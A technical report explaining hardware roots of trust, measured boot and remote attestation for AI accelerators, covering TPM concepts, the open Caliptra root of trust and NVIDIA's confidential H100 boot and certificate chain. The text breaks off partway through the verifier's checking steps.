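# Hardware roots of trust and attestation for neural network accelerators

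## Roots of trust, measurement and attestation: the background

Remote attestation lets a computing device give a distant party signed evidence of which hardware it is and which code its operator set it up to run. This evidence depends on a root of trust, the part of a chip that everyone has to assume is correct because all other checks depend on it. The root of trust is usually read-only code and a secret fused in at manufacture. Attestation and roots of trust come from personal computers and servers, and chipmakers have since extended them to neural network accelerators, the GPUs and more specialised chips that train and run AI models. *EnclaveX* (2026) lists NVIDIA's data centre GPUs from the H100 onwards and Graphcore's IPU, a processor designed for machine learning, among the examples.

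The need arises because the party with something at stake often does not own the machine. For example, a company that has trained a language model may rent a server with eight GPUs to run it. The cloud provider's administrators control that server. With enough privileges, they could copy the model's weights out of memory, read customers' prompts, or secretly run a cheaper model in place of the one the company supplied. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), which presents a design for shielding cloud workloads from cloud operators, notes that companies mostly deal with this risk by contract. Encrypting data on disk and on the network helps only partly, because the data is normally unencrypted in memory while a processor works on it.

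Sometimes the organisation that runs a model has to prove to others which model it ran. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that scores grant proposals with a confidential model. The agency keeps the model secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it, but applicants still have reason to want proof that the agency used the model and scoring rubric it announced.

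Evidence about a distant machine can answer four different questions:

1. Which device is it? It might be a genuine GPU of a certain make, or software imitating one.
2. Which firmware does it run? Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and controls it.
3. Which program did it load? On an accelerator this means the code that computes the neural network, and in some designs the weights as well.
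4. Which instructions did it execute? A processor that loaded the right program can still depart from it, for instance when an attacker corrupts its memory during the run.

The GPU, its firmware and the model it loads each need a separate check, because a genuine GPU can run firmware with a known vulnerability, and sound firmware can load the wrong model.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

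A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated one. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, so the function's security depends on how hard they are to find. According to *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013), finding such a pair for the older function SHA-1 was supposed to take about 2^80 attempts, but by 2013 cryptographers had lowered the estimate to about 2^61.5, some 370,000 times fewer. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of code or configuration that a device records before the code runs.

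A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. The private key that signs attestation reports is called the attestation key.

A public key doesn't show which chip it belongs to, so the verifier also needs a certificate. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder. Certificates form chains, in which a manufacturer's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the certificate of the key in one particular chip. A verifier who already has the manufacturer's root public key can follow the chain to check the key of a chip they have never encountered.

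### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small piece of code in read-only memory starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the operating-system kernel, and the kernel loads drivers and applications. Each stage has full control of the machine before the next one begins, so it is well placed to check that next stage.

In secure boot, each stage verifies the signature on its successor and runs it only if the signature is valid. In measured boot, each stage hashes its successor and records the hash, whether or not anybody has approved the code. Secure boot keeps unapproved code out but leaves no record that a distant party could examine. Measured boot leaves the record and stops nothing. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) states the philosophy openly: a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, provided it reports that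 state accurately. (The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a small security chip found on most business PCs, and the Trusted Computing Group is the industry consortium that specifies it. Its latest version of the specification, *TPM 2.0 Library*, version 185, dates from March 2026.)

Osborn and Challener considered measured boot much more comprehensive than the first version of Microsoft's Secure Boot, in which the firmware only checked a signature on the bootloader. That judgment is fair, but measured boot and secure boot do different jobs, and a machine can use both. A valid signature identifies who approved the code, but it stays valid after the vendor discovers a vulnerability in that version. A verifier can use a hash to identify the exact version, but learns little from a hash it has never seen. The Trusted Computing Group therefore describes a hybrid in which the platform records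 both the signer and the hash, so that a verifier can accept a vendor's code in general and still reject one withdrawn release.

The first stage belongs to the root of trust because no earlier code exists to measure it. The Trusted Computing Group defines a root of trust as a component whose misbehavior nobody can detect, so a buyer can only rely on the manufacturer's certificate and perhaps on an expert evaluation of the design. NIST, the US standards agency, advises in *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2022) that designers keep the root of trust as small as possible. It also notes that if the root is in unchangeable hardware, the manufacturer may be unable to patch a mistake there.

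### The extend rule

A boot can involve dozens of components, and a security chip has little protected memory. The chip therefore folds all the measurements into a single register instead of storing a list. Software cannot write to this register. It can only ask the chip to extend it, by the rule

new = H(old || H(component))

where H is the hash function, "old" is the current content of the register and || joins two strings end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero and the machine boots a bootloader B, an operating-system kernel K and a driver D:

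- R1 = H(0 || H(B))
- R2 = H(R1 || H(K))
- R3 = H(R2 || H(D))

If someone modifies K, H(K) changes, which changes R2 and therefore R3, even though D is the same. If D loads before K, the chip hashes different strings at the second and third steps, so R3 also differs.

In a toy example, we can replace the hash step with the rule new = (3 × old + m) mod 97, where m is the component's measurement and "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. The measurements of B, K and D are 12, 45 and 7.

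| Boot sequence | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, K, D (12, 45, 7) | 12 | 81 | 56 |
| K modified (12, 46, 7) | 12 | 82 | 59 |
| K and D swapped (12, 7, 45) | 12 | 43 | 77 |

An attacker who has modified K can work backwards through the toy rule, find that a driver with measurement 4 would bring the register back to 56, and so hide the change. A real hash function must prevent this. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a component that would set the register to a chosen value.

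The bootloader extends the register with the operating-system kernel's hash before giving the kernel control. A tampered kernel can therefore add further measurements but cannot remove its own, because the registers that hold boot measurements return to their starting value only when the platform restarts.

A final register value is hard to interpret when many combinations of components are legitimate, so the platform also keeps a log of the individual measurements. A verifier replays the log through the extend rule and compares the result with the register. If the two match, the log is accurate, and the verifier can judge each entry separately. The log needs no protection of its own, because an edited log would no longer produce the register's value.

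### One attestation exchange

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for attestation on behalf of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet protocols. One of their use cases is the protection of a machine learning model, and it fits the company with the rented server. The company has placed its weights there in encrypted form and will release the decryption key only to a machine in a known state. The server is the prover, the party that produces evidence. The company's key service is the verifier, the party that checks it. (Birkholz and colleagues divide the second role between a verifier, who assesses the evidence, and a relying party, who acts on the result. Here the key service does both.)

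1. The verifier generates a nonce, an unpredictable number for use in this exchange only, and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover's security hardware combines the nonce with the current register values and signs them with the attestation key. The server returns this report together with the measurement log and the certificates.
3. The verifier follows the certificate chain from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root key and checks that no issuer has revoked a certificate along the way. It then checks the signature on the report.
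4. It confirms that the nonce in the report is the one it sent.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good hashes, which usually come from whoever makes the firmware or software.
6. It applies its policy and either releases the key or refuses.

The nonce provides freshness, the guarantee that a message is current. Without it, an administrator could record a good report, install different software and replay the recording. But Birkholz and colleagues explain that a matching nonce proves only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, and that the measurements inside may be much older. For example, a server that booted in March can sign its March measurements in June. The machine's state can also change just after the report is signed.

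An administrator might also try to get the TPM to sign a made-up report. The TPM specification prevents this by restricting what an attestation key may sign. Every genuine report starts with a fixed marker value, and the TPM will not sign outside data with the attestation key if that data starts with the same marker.

Another risk is that the report is authentic but the decryption key ends up outside the environment it describes. Designers usually handle this by having the protected environment generate a fresh key pair and include the public key in the report. The verifier can then encrypt its reply so that only the environment it has checked can read it. Asad and colleagues tie the keys for encrypted web connections to attestation reports in this way.

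Attestation depends on the secrecy of the attestation key, and therefore on the factory where the key is provisioned. A manufacturer may create the key elsewhere and copy it into the chip, or let the chip generate it internally, as Caliptra, an open root of trust for data centre chips, does by deriving its keys from a fused secret. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the provisioning process can forge evidence. Internal generation reduces this danger because the private key never leaves the chip, but the manufacturer must still ensure that it certifies the chip's public key and not one substituted by an intruder.

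If the checks succeed, the certificates identify the device, and the measurements identify the firmware it runs and the program it loaded, as far up the chain as the platform measured.

### Trusted execution environments

Measured boot alone does not stop an administrator from reading memory after the machine has started. A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds that protection. It is a hardware-isolated region whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. The processor encrypts the region's memory with keys that never leave the hardware and enforces access rules that apply even to the most privileged software.

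On cloud servers, the most privileged software is normally the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into virtual machines for different customers and can ordinarily read everything inside them. A TEE removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

TEEs differ in how much software they protect. Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects part of a single application, called a secure enclave. The TCB can then be very small, but developers have to divide their program into protected and unprotected parts and design a safe interface between them. AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Existing software then runs with few changes, but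 users have to trust a whole guest operating system. CVMs are usually more practical for large AI workloads because these rely on complex drivers and libraries.

When a CVM starts, the hardware measures its initial contents before the guest operating system runs. According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating-system kernel, the initial file system and the user software. The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key that chains to AMD or Intel. A customer can then run the exchange described above with the virtual machine itself, wherever the physical server is.

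The hypervisor still schedules the CVM and can starve it of resources or shut it down, because TEEs protect confidentiality and integrity but do not guarantee availability. Asad and colleagues also mostly leave out side channels (leaks through timing or memory access patterns), and they assume that whoever houses the hardware will not attack it physically. This assumption matters because, since 2024, researchers have broken TEE protections on machines they could physically access.

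### How a CPU drives an accelerator

A program on the CPU directs a GPU through a driver. The GPU does not boot an operating system and run applications by itself. The work proceeds roughly as follows.

The driver reserves space in device memory, the accelerator's own memory, and copies the model's weights and the kernels there over PCIe, the link that connects a CPU to its peripherals. A kernel here is a program that runs on the GPU, such as a routine that multiplies two matrices, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. The driver then writes commands into a command queue, a buffer that both the driver and the GPU can access. A typical command specifies a kernel to run, the addresses of its inputs and the number of parallel threads. The driver signals that new commands are waiting, and the GPU fetches them by direct memory access (DMA), reading the computer's main memory without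 the CPU having to copy the data piece by piece. The GPU runs the kernels and leaves the results in device memory, and the driver copies back whatever the program on the CPU needs. Producing a single word of a language model's answer can take hundreds of kernel launches.

An instruction stream is the ordered sequence of instructions sent to or executed by a processor. On such a machine, the term can therefore refer either to the commands that the CPU sends or to the machine instructions that the accelerator's cores execute inside each kernel.

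*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's technology, explains that a CVM's protection ends at the CPU and its private memory. When the program and its driver run inside a CVM, an ordinary device cannot read the encrypted pages, so the driver has to put weights, kernels and commands in a shared buffer outside them. The device can collect the data from this buffer by DMA, but the hypervisor can access it too. The data then crosses PCIe unencrypted and stays unencrypted in device memory, which holds most of what the customer wanted to protect.

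The hypervisor threatens the integrity of the computation as well as its secrecy. If it can write to the shared buffer, it can replace a kernel or redirect a command, and the GPU will carry out the altered work. It also decides which devices the virtual machine can use, so it could substitute a software imitation for the GPU. The CVM's measurement would still be correct after either attack, because nothing inside the CVM would have changed. A customer who checked only the CPU's report would therefore have good evidence about the program that sends commands to the GPU, but no evidence about the GPU itself, which does nearly all the arithmetic.

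The accelerator therefore needs its own root of trust, and the link needs encryption from inside the CVM to inside the accelerator. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have both. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), they work only with a CPU TEE as host, and the system encrypts and authenticates all command buffers, kernels and data that cross PCIe. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the two pieces of evidence that the verifier must examine on an Intel server, a signed TDX report on the virtual machine and an attestation report from the GPU. Birkholz and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a composite device, in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead component gathers it for the verifier.

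### What a matching hash leaves open

Even if both reports are in order, the fourth question remains open, because a measurement describes code as it was before it ran. NIST describes a class of attack called return-oriented programming, in which the attacker overwrites the return addresses that a program keeps in memory to make it jump between fragments of its own code in an unintended order. The attacker adds no code, so a hash of the program would be the same before and after the attack. Detecting the attack requires control-flow attestation, which provides evidence of the path the program took while running.

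A broader limit of all hash-based attestation, on CPUs and accelerators alike, is that a hash identifies code but does not show that the code is harmless. A program that leaks its users' prompts has a stable hash, and if someone adds that hash to the list of reference values, every attestation check will succeed. Attestation does not rule out bugs either. Asad and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit a flaw in an application inside a TEE just as well as outside one. People must decide whether code belongs on the list by reading it, testing it or choosing to trust its author. Bicakci makes a similar distinction for the grant agency. Attestation can show an applicant that the declared model scored the unaltered proposal, but judging whether the score was fair still requires model audits, bias analyses and human review panels.

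## Caliptra: an open root of trust for data centre chips

Caliptra is a root of trust whose design anyone can download. It is a block of circuitry with its own small processor and software. Chip makers build it into a larger chip, such as a CPU, a GPU or a storage controller, to give that chip an identity and keep a signed record of its firmware. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, Microsoft's announcement of that version (Bryankel, 2025). The work began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs for data centres. The CHIPS Alliance, a consortium for open chip designs, now hosts the source code.

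Caliptra's founders wanted the roots of trust inside chips to be more consistent. The Open Compute Project explains that these roots of trust had uneven security properties, and that the industry compensated with separate root-of-trust chips on the motherboard. Confidential computing requires more than this, because each chip has to prove that it is trustworthy.

### What the project publishes and what the chip maker adds

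The project publishes a specification, a circuit description, the read-only code that runs first and the firmware that runs after it. The circuit description is source code from which design software generates logic gates. In *Caliptra*, the main specification, CHIPS Alliance asks chip makers to adopt the code without modification. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts 1,640,145 gates in the complete subsystem, about 62% of them for cryptography. The subsystem is tiny compared with a data centre chip, and CHIPS Alliance expects the block to occupy less than a square millimetre.

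The chip maker must supply the memory, fuses and physical noise source for random numbers that surround the published core, according to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025). It also handles the physical layout, the protections against physical attack that depend on the layout, factory testing and certification, none of which the specification covers. Finally, it must run the factory service that certifies each chip's key.

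Chip makers can use Caliptra in two modes. In passive mode, the vendor's own code starts the chip and decides what may run. Caliptra measures and signs, which gives the rest of the chip measured boot only. In subsystem mode, introduced in version 2.0, Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip and also authorises the other firmware, which adds secure boot.

### From the fused secret to a signing key

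Every chip has its own random seed in fuses that the factory can program only once. After power-on, the boot runs as follows:

1. Caliptra's hardware reads the seed, which the fuses hold in encrypted form, and decrypts it with a key built into the circuit. It calculates the device secret, uses it to derive the chip's first identity and then erases it. Software cannot read these values and can only tell the hardware which stored key to use.
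2. The read-only code sets up two identity keys. The initial device identity depends on the device secret alone, and the manufacturer certifies it at the factory. The local device identity also depends on an additional secret that the buyer can burn into two 16-byte fuse slots.
3. The rest of the chip may need some code or settings before Caliptra's firmware is ready. The chip's own read-only code hands Caliptra a measurement of each such item. Caliptra has room for eight at this stage, and a chip that exceeds the limit must disable attestation until the next full restart.
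4. Caliptra's firmware arrives in two parts, the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware. The FMC is the first code in the sequence that anyone can change after manufacture. The read-only code checks the signatures of the chip's vendor and its owner, and compares both parts with the hashes in the signed header.
5. The read-only code derives a new secret for the FMC from the previous secret and the FMC's hash. It turns the new secret into a key pair, signs a certificate for the public key and starts the FMC.
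6. The FMC repeats this step for the runtime firmware. It hands over the new secret and withholds its own.

The last two steps follow a scheme of the Trusted Computing Group named DICE, for Device Identifier Composition Engine. In simplified form, the derivation is

CDI_FMC = HMAC(CDI_L, S || H(FMC))

CDI_RT = HMAC(CDI_FMC, H(RT))

A CDI, or compound device identifier, is the secret that belongs to one stage. CDI_L is the CDI for the local device identity, S is the chip's security state (for example, whether its debugging port is open), and RT is the runtime firmware. HMAC is a keyed hash that mixes a secret with a message so that nobody can predict the result without the secret or recover the secret from the result. A fixed procedure then turns each CDI into a key pair, so the same chip with the same firmware derives the same keys at every start and doesn't need to store them.

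Suppose an accelerator normally boots an FMC, F. An attacker who has stolen the signing keys changes one instruction in F and signs the result, F\*. The signature check succeeds, but the read-only code now computes F\*'s secret as HMAC(CDI_L, S || H(F\*)), which bears no recognisable relation to F's secret. F\* can calculate H(F), since F is public, but it can't reproduce F's secret without CDI_L, which stays in a hardware vault that firmware cannot read. F\* can therefore sign only with a new key. The read-only code has already issued a certificate for this key that contains H(F\*), so a verifier who compares that hash with the reference value will reject the report.

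The five kinds of key form a chain:

| Key | What the key depends on | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity | Device secret | Manufacturer |
| Local device identity | Device secret and the buyer's added secret | Initial device identity |
| FMC key | Previous secret, security state, hash of the FMC | Local device identity |
| Runtime key | Previous secret, hash of the runtime firmware | FMC key |
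| Report-signing keys | Runtime secret, measurements of other firmware | Runtime key |

DICE ties a key to the code that the chip loaded, so an attacker who exploits a bug in F while it is running can use F's key. Updating F remedies this, because the repaired version receives a secret that the attacker cannot calculate from F's secret, and verifiers can stop accepting H(F).

The buyer's added secret guards against theft at the factory. Someone who copied a chip's device secret before delivery could imitate its initial identity forever, because that identity can't be renewed. Once the buyer burns in a secret of their own, the thief can no longer derive the local identity. The protection is weakest at first registration, when the buyer must verify that the local identity comes from the chip and not from a thief on the network. CHIPS Alliance says the initial identity can't be the only evidence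 at this point.

Version 1.0 had another gap at the factory. An intruder between the chip and the signing service could submit a certificate request for their own key, and the manufacturer would certify that key as belonging to a genuine chip. Version 2.0 authenticates these requests. It also lets Caliptra generate the seed internally, although manufacturers may still supply it from an external machine, which then has a copy.

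### Measuring the rest of the chip

An accelerator runs much more firmware than Caliptra's own, and each stage of that firmware records the next stage's measurement in Caliptra. Caliptra has 32 measurement registers of 384 bits each, which it updates using the extend rule.

Caliptra can also replace its own firmware without a restart, so it keeps a cumulative measurement as well as a current one, which alone would not show earlier versions. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a chip that started with version A and now runs version C, while version B has a known vulnerability. If the chip ran B in between, B may have interfered with other parts of the chip before C replaced it. The current measurement is the same whether or not B ran, but the cumulative register would contain the chain A, B, C instead of A, C. Malicious code in B could alter measurements of other firmware that Caliptra keeps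 in ordinary memory, but could not remove B's own entry from the register. A verifier who replays the log would find B and could reject the chip until its next full restart.

Other components get a similar history with a restart counter. If a component boots firmware A, restarts once, changes to B and restarts twice more, its chain is A, A, B, B, B. The verifier can reconstruct this chain from two log entries and the final count of four.

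When a verifier sends a nonce, Caliptra signs it with a key whose certificate contains these measurements. Other firmware on the chip can also request such signatures. An accelerator can use them to answer queries in SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol that devices in a server use to prove their identity and state.

Caliptra's weak point is that it depends on other code for most of what it reports. The specification's threat table includes manipulated measurements sent by the surrounding chip but lists no countermeasure. The measurement chain offers some protection, because an earlier stage has measured any firmware that might misreport its successor. But if the chip maker's own read-only code is faulty, Caliptra will still sign every later measurement, even though all of them are in doubt.

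### Preventing a return to old firmware

An attacker may try to reinstall old firmware with a known bug, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, Caliptra's firmware has a security version number in its signed header, and fuses on the chip hold a counter that can only go up. The read-only code refuses any firmware whose number is below the counter.

For example, a vendor finds a security hole in firmware number 3 and releases number 4. The chip accepts both until the counter reaches 4, after which number 3 can never boot again. This delay lets cloud operators go back to the previous version if an update causes trouble, but it also means the old code can still run after a fix is released, until the counter is raised. The counter must be able to reach at least 64, and CHIPS Alliance expects vendors to raise it sparingly.

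Vendors who prevent rollback by other means can disable the check with a fuse. The FMC's certificate includes this setting in its measurements and also gives the firmware's number and the counter's value, so a remote verifier can detect a chip with weak protection. The counter covers only Caliptra's own firmware. If someone rolls back other firmware on the accelerator, its measurement changes, but the chip maker's design determines whether the chip refuses to run it.

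### Quantum-resistant signatures and newer versions

A large quantum computer could calculate private keys from the elliptic-curve public keys that most attestation systems use. Roots of trust need protection against this attack early, because chips stay in service for years and nobody can rewrite their read-only code. Caliptra's initial identity certificate expires in the year 9999.

Version 2.0, which Microsoft and its partners released in April 2025, added ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Each certificate now has both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature, so a forger would have to break both schemes to deceive a verifier who checks both. In Kelly's breakdown, Adams Bridge, the accelerator for the new cryptography, is the largest component at 521,368 gates, nearly twice as many as the elliptic-curve engine.

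The main additions in Caliptra 2.1, released in October 2025, are ML-KEM (a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on encryption keys) and a system that manages the keys of self-encrypting storage drives (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra releases*). *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) describes how ML-KEM and ML-DSA share hardware to save space. In its programme for an October 2026 summit, CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a version 2.2 that can receive firmware over USB and has undergone wider design testing.

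### What openness lets outsiders check

Bryankel argues that open publication lets independent parties verify chip makers' security claims. This is true of the design, because researchers can read the code and run the published tests, and specialist firms have examined it. NCC Group's (2023) review of Caliptra for Microsoft aimed, among other things, to check that nobody could silently drop a measurement and to assess the defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's power or clock to make it skip a check.

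Customers cannot tell from the published design files whether the chip they receive matches them. The manufacturer's software first turns the circuit description into gates, then engineers place and wire them, and a foundry produces the silicon. A manufacturer, or an intruder at any of these steps, could add a few gates that leak the device secret.

Attestation can't reveal whether a manufacturer has altered the circuit or the read-only code. The certificate for the initial identity shows only that the manufacturer vouches for a key, and a manufacturer would issue the same certificate for an altered circuit. Nothing measures the read-only code, so a modified version could report any hashes its author chose. An inspector could open a chip and compare it with the layout under an electron microscope, but this would normally ruin the chip and wouldn't show whether other chips had been altered.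 The inspector would also need the layout, which the project doesn't publish.

Caliptra's changeable firmware is easier to check. Anyone can compile the published source and compare the hash of the result with the one in the chip's certificate. The hashes will match only if the vendor used the same source and the build gives identical results each time. The check also relies on the hardware and read-only code that produced the certificate being trustworthy.

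So openness reduces the risk of design mistakes but does little against deliberate changes in manufacture. Most cloud customers still benefit, since they have to trust the chip maker anyway and honest mistakes are common. Openness would help much less if the verifier considered the manufacturer an opponent, as rival states might. With a shared design, however, a flaw in the common read-only code could affect several manufacturers' chips at once.

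### Separate chips, OpenTitan and the state of adoption

The older arrangement is a separate root-of-trust chip on the board. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes one, a low-power microcontroller on servers and network equipment that identifies and measures the platform. A separate chip can protect a server whose other chips have no good root of trust. However, CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can defeat its checks by inserting a device on the wires between chips, which is much harder when the root of trust is inside the processor. The two approaches can be used together, as Google does. OpenTitan is also an open design, but it covers a complete security chip, while Caliptra is a component that companies build into their own chips. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that Caliptra reuses parts of OpenTitan, and that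 a second OpenTitan generation will support quantum-resistant secure boot and attestation. As with Caliptra, OpenTitan's published design files don't prove that a manufactured chip matches them.

As of late 2026, it is unclear which AI accelerators contain Caliptra. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted early on that it would go into every data centre chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD and NVIDIA. Bryankel reports broad adoption but names no product. The best lead is Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, which lists Caliptra as the root of trust for measurement for "each silicon package", though that entry does not specifically mention Google's TPU accelerators. Google (2025) lists an integrated root of trust as a feature of its Ironwood TPU but does not identify the design. AMD (2026) advertises secure boot in its MI400 GPUs without naming Caliptra.

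None of these documents confirms that any accelerator contains Caliptra, but product announcements rarely go into such detail, so they don't rule it out. NVIDIA helped found the project, but its confidential GPUs, the best-documented accelerators with attestation, use NVIDIA's own boot chain.

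## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs: how the chip boots and proves its identity

NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing built in. A customer can check the chip's identity and firmware before sending it any secrets. NVIDIA's white papers outline the scheme but omit many details. In the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a developer asked how two of the chip's security engines work, and the reply was that NVIDIA does not document them further.

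Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to the closed libraries and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could watch everything the driver sent to the GPU but not the processors inside it, so some of what they write about the inside of the chip is inference.

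### The boot sequence

Besides the cores that do the arithmetic, the H100 has three small processors that matter here. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that follows. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and answers requests from the driver. SEC2, the secure processor, decrypts and verifies data and commands from the confidential virtual machine (CVM).

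Many boards also carry an external root of trust, a separate security chip next to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* identifies it as Microchip's CEC1736 controller. According to Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023), NVIDIA introduced this arrangement with Ampere, the generation before Hopper. In a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about how SEC2 relates to the root of trust, an NVIDIA engineer explained that the external chip controls the flash memory holding the GPU's firmware and authorises updates to it, so it is also the natural place to check what the flash contains. The chip can report on itself and on the flash directly to the server's management system, without going through the GPU's driver.

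The operator of the server first switches the GPU to confidential mode. The setting survives a restart and takes effect at the next reset, when the GPU locks its memory and erases it. The boot then runs as follows:

1. The external chip starts, reads the FSP's firmware from flash and authenticates it.
2. The FSP's own read-only code authenticates the same firmware a second time and runs it. On a board without the external chip, this is the only check.
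3. The customer's CVM starts and loads NVIDIA's driver. The driver package includes two pieces of firmware for the GSP, a small first stage (the first mutable code, or FMC) and a much larger resource manager. The driver puts both in ordinary, unprotected memory, where the GPU can fetch them.
4. The driver sends the FSP a message with the address of the FMC, its SHA-384 hash, a signature and an RSA public key.
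5. The FSP copies the FMC, verifies the signature and starts it.
6. The FMC reserves memory on the GPU, copies the resource manager there, authenticates it and starts it.
7. The GSP starts SEC2.

In steps 5 and 6, the FSP copies the image before checking it. The hypervisor can write to the unprotected memory, so if the FSP checked the image there first, an attacker could replace it before it was copied.

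The public documents don't explain how the FSP verifies the public key in step 4. The driver supplies this key along with the signature, and anyone can make a signature that matches their own key. The FSP presumably compares the key with a value stored in the chip, but *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, only describes a check against the key and hash that the driver provides.

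The boot sequence is a secure boot, because each stage runs only if NVIDIA has signed it. The H100 performs a measured boot at the same time. According to NVIDIA's engineer, a separate block of hardware registers holds the measurements, and firmware can extend these registers.

### Where the public accounts disagree

The sources disagree on which processor produces the attestation report, though they agree on the order in which the FSP and GSP start. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites a 2023 NVIDIA talk that assigns the job to the FSP, and NVIDIA patents that assign it to SEC2. The engineer on the forum says a partition of the GSP's firmware signs the report. The reconstruction is also inconsistent on this point. Following the patents, it describes the fused identity key as accessible only to SEC2, but it links the key's certificate to the GSP's read-only boot code.

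The role of SEC2 in the boot is unclear too. The engineer puts it at the end of the chain, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 isn't involved in booting Hopper GPUs or those of the next generation, Blackwell. Both can be right if the documentation refers only to loading the GSP's firmware, which did depend on SEC2 on Ampere. But the IBM and Ohio State researchers found driver code suggesting that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can start the GSP in place of the FSP, so NVIDIA may support two boot paths.

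The researchers argue that how the work is divided among these processors makes no difference to security, since all of them are inside the trusted boundary. That is right for a customer, who has to trust all of them anyway, but the division matters more to someone judging how serious a particular bug is. The resource manager is a large program that handles requests from outside the GPU, and it would be useful to know whether an attacker who took it over could also use the attestation key.

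### Closing the host's view of the GPU

On an ordinary GPU, the server's administrators can read and change the control registers through BAR0, a 16 MB range of addresses that the GPU exposes over PCIe. With the same access in confidential mode, a hostile administrator could reconfigure a GPU that had just passed attestation. The H100 therefore boots with a firewall that hides most registers from the host and blocks access to the protected region of GPU memory, which holds the customer's code and data.

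*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tests the firewall with a program that acts as the hostile administrator. The program reads all of BAR0 four bytes at a time, which takes 4,194,304 (0x400000) reads. It ran on an H100 with confidential mode off and then on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
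| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that return a value falls from about 333,000 to 1,042. Errors also nearly disappear, because the firewall returns zero for both hidden and nonexistent registers. An attacker therefore can't map which addresses are in use.

NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that operators can manage the card, but it has not published what most of them do. The researchers couldn't tell whether any of the 1,042 readable registers is dangerous and called on NVIDIA to document them. The true number may be higher, because a readable register can contain zero. The scan also didn't test writing to registers, which would be the more direct way to interfere with a computation.

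### The identity key and the attestation key

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique 384-bit elliptic-curve private key, called the device identity key, into the fuses of each H100. Nertney writes that NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. If there are copies to destroy, the private key must exist outside the chip for a while, and customers can't check what happens to it then. Once it is in the chip, no software or firmware can read it, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), which describes the same arrangement for Blackwell.

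The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key. At every full reset, it derives this key from a secret stored in its fuses and the measurements of certain firmware, much as Caliptra derives its keys. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

As with Caliptra, an attacker who steals the key of a flawed firmware version can't use it to sign a convincing report for the repaired version, because NVIDIA's verifier compares the firmware identifier in the key's certificate with the report. This protection covers only the firmware used to derive the key, and the public documents don't list those components.

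Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Whose key it certifies | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This GPU with its current firmware | Device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | This GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | Model authority | Driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's authority for the GPU model | NVIDIA's root authority | Driver |
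| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | Itself | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The substitution in the last row is necessary because a root certificate is self-signed. An attacker who had tampered with the driver could supply their own root and build a consistent chain below it.

### From a request to an accepted report

The verifier can be a program inside the CVM or a service elsewhere. With a verifier inside the CVM, the check runs as follows:

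1. The verifier generates a random nonce, which Nertney says must have at least 128 bits. It collects the certificates, puts in its own root certificate and verifies each signature up to the root.
2. It asks NVIDIA's certificate status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. The status request has a nonce too, so nobody can replay an old answer from before a revocation.
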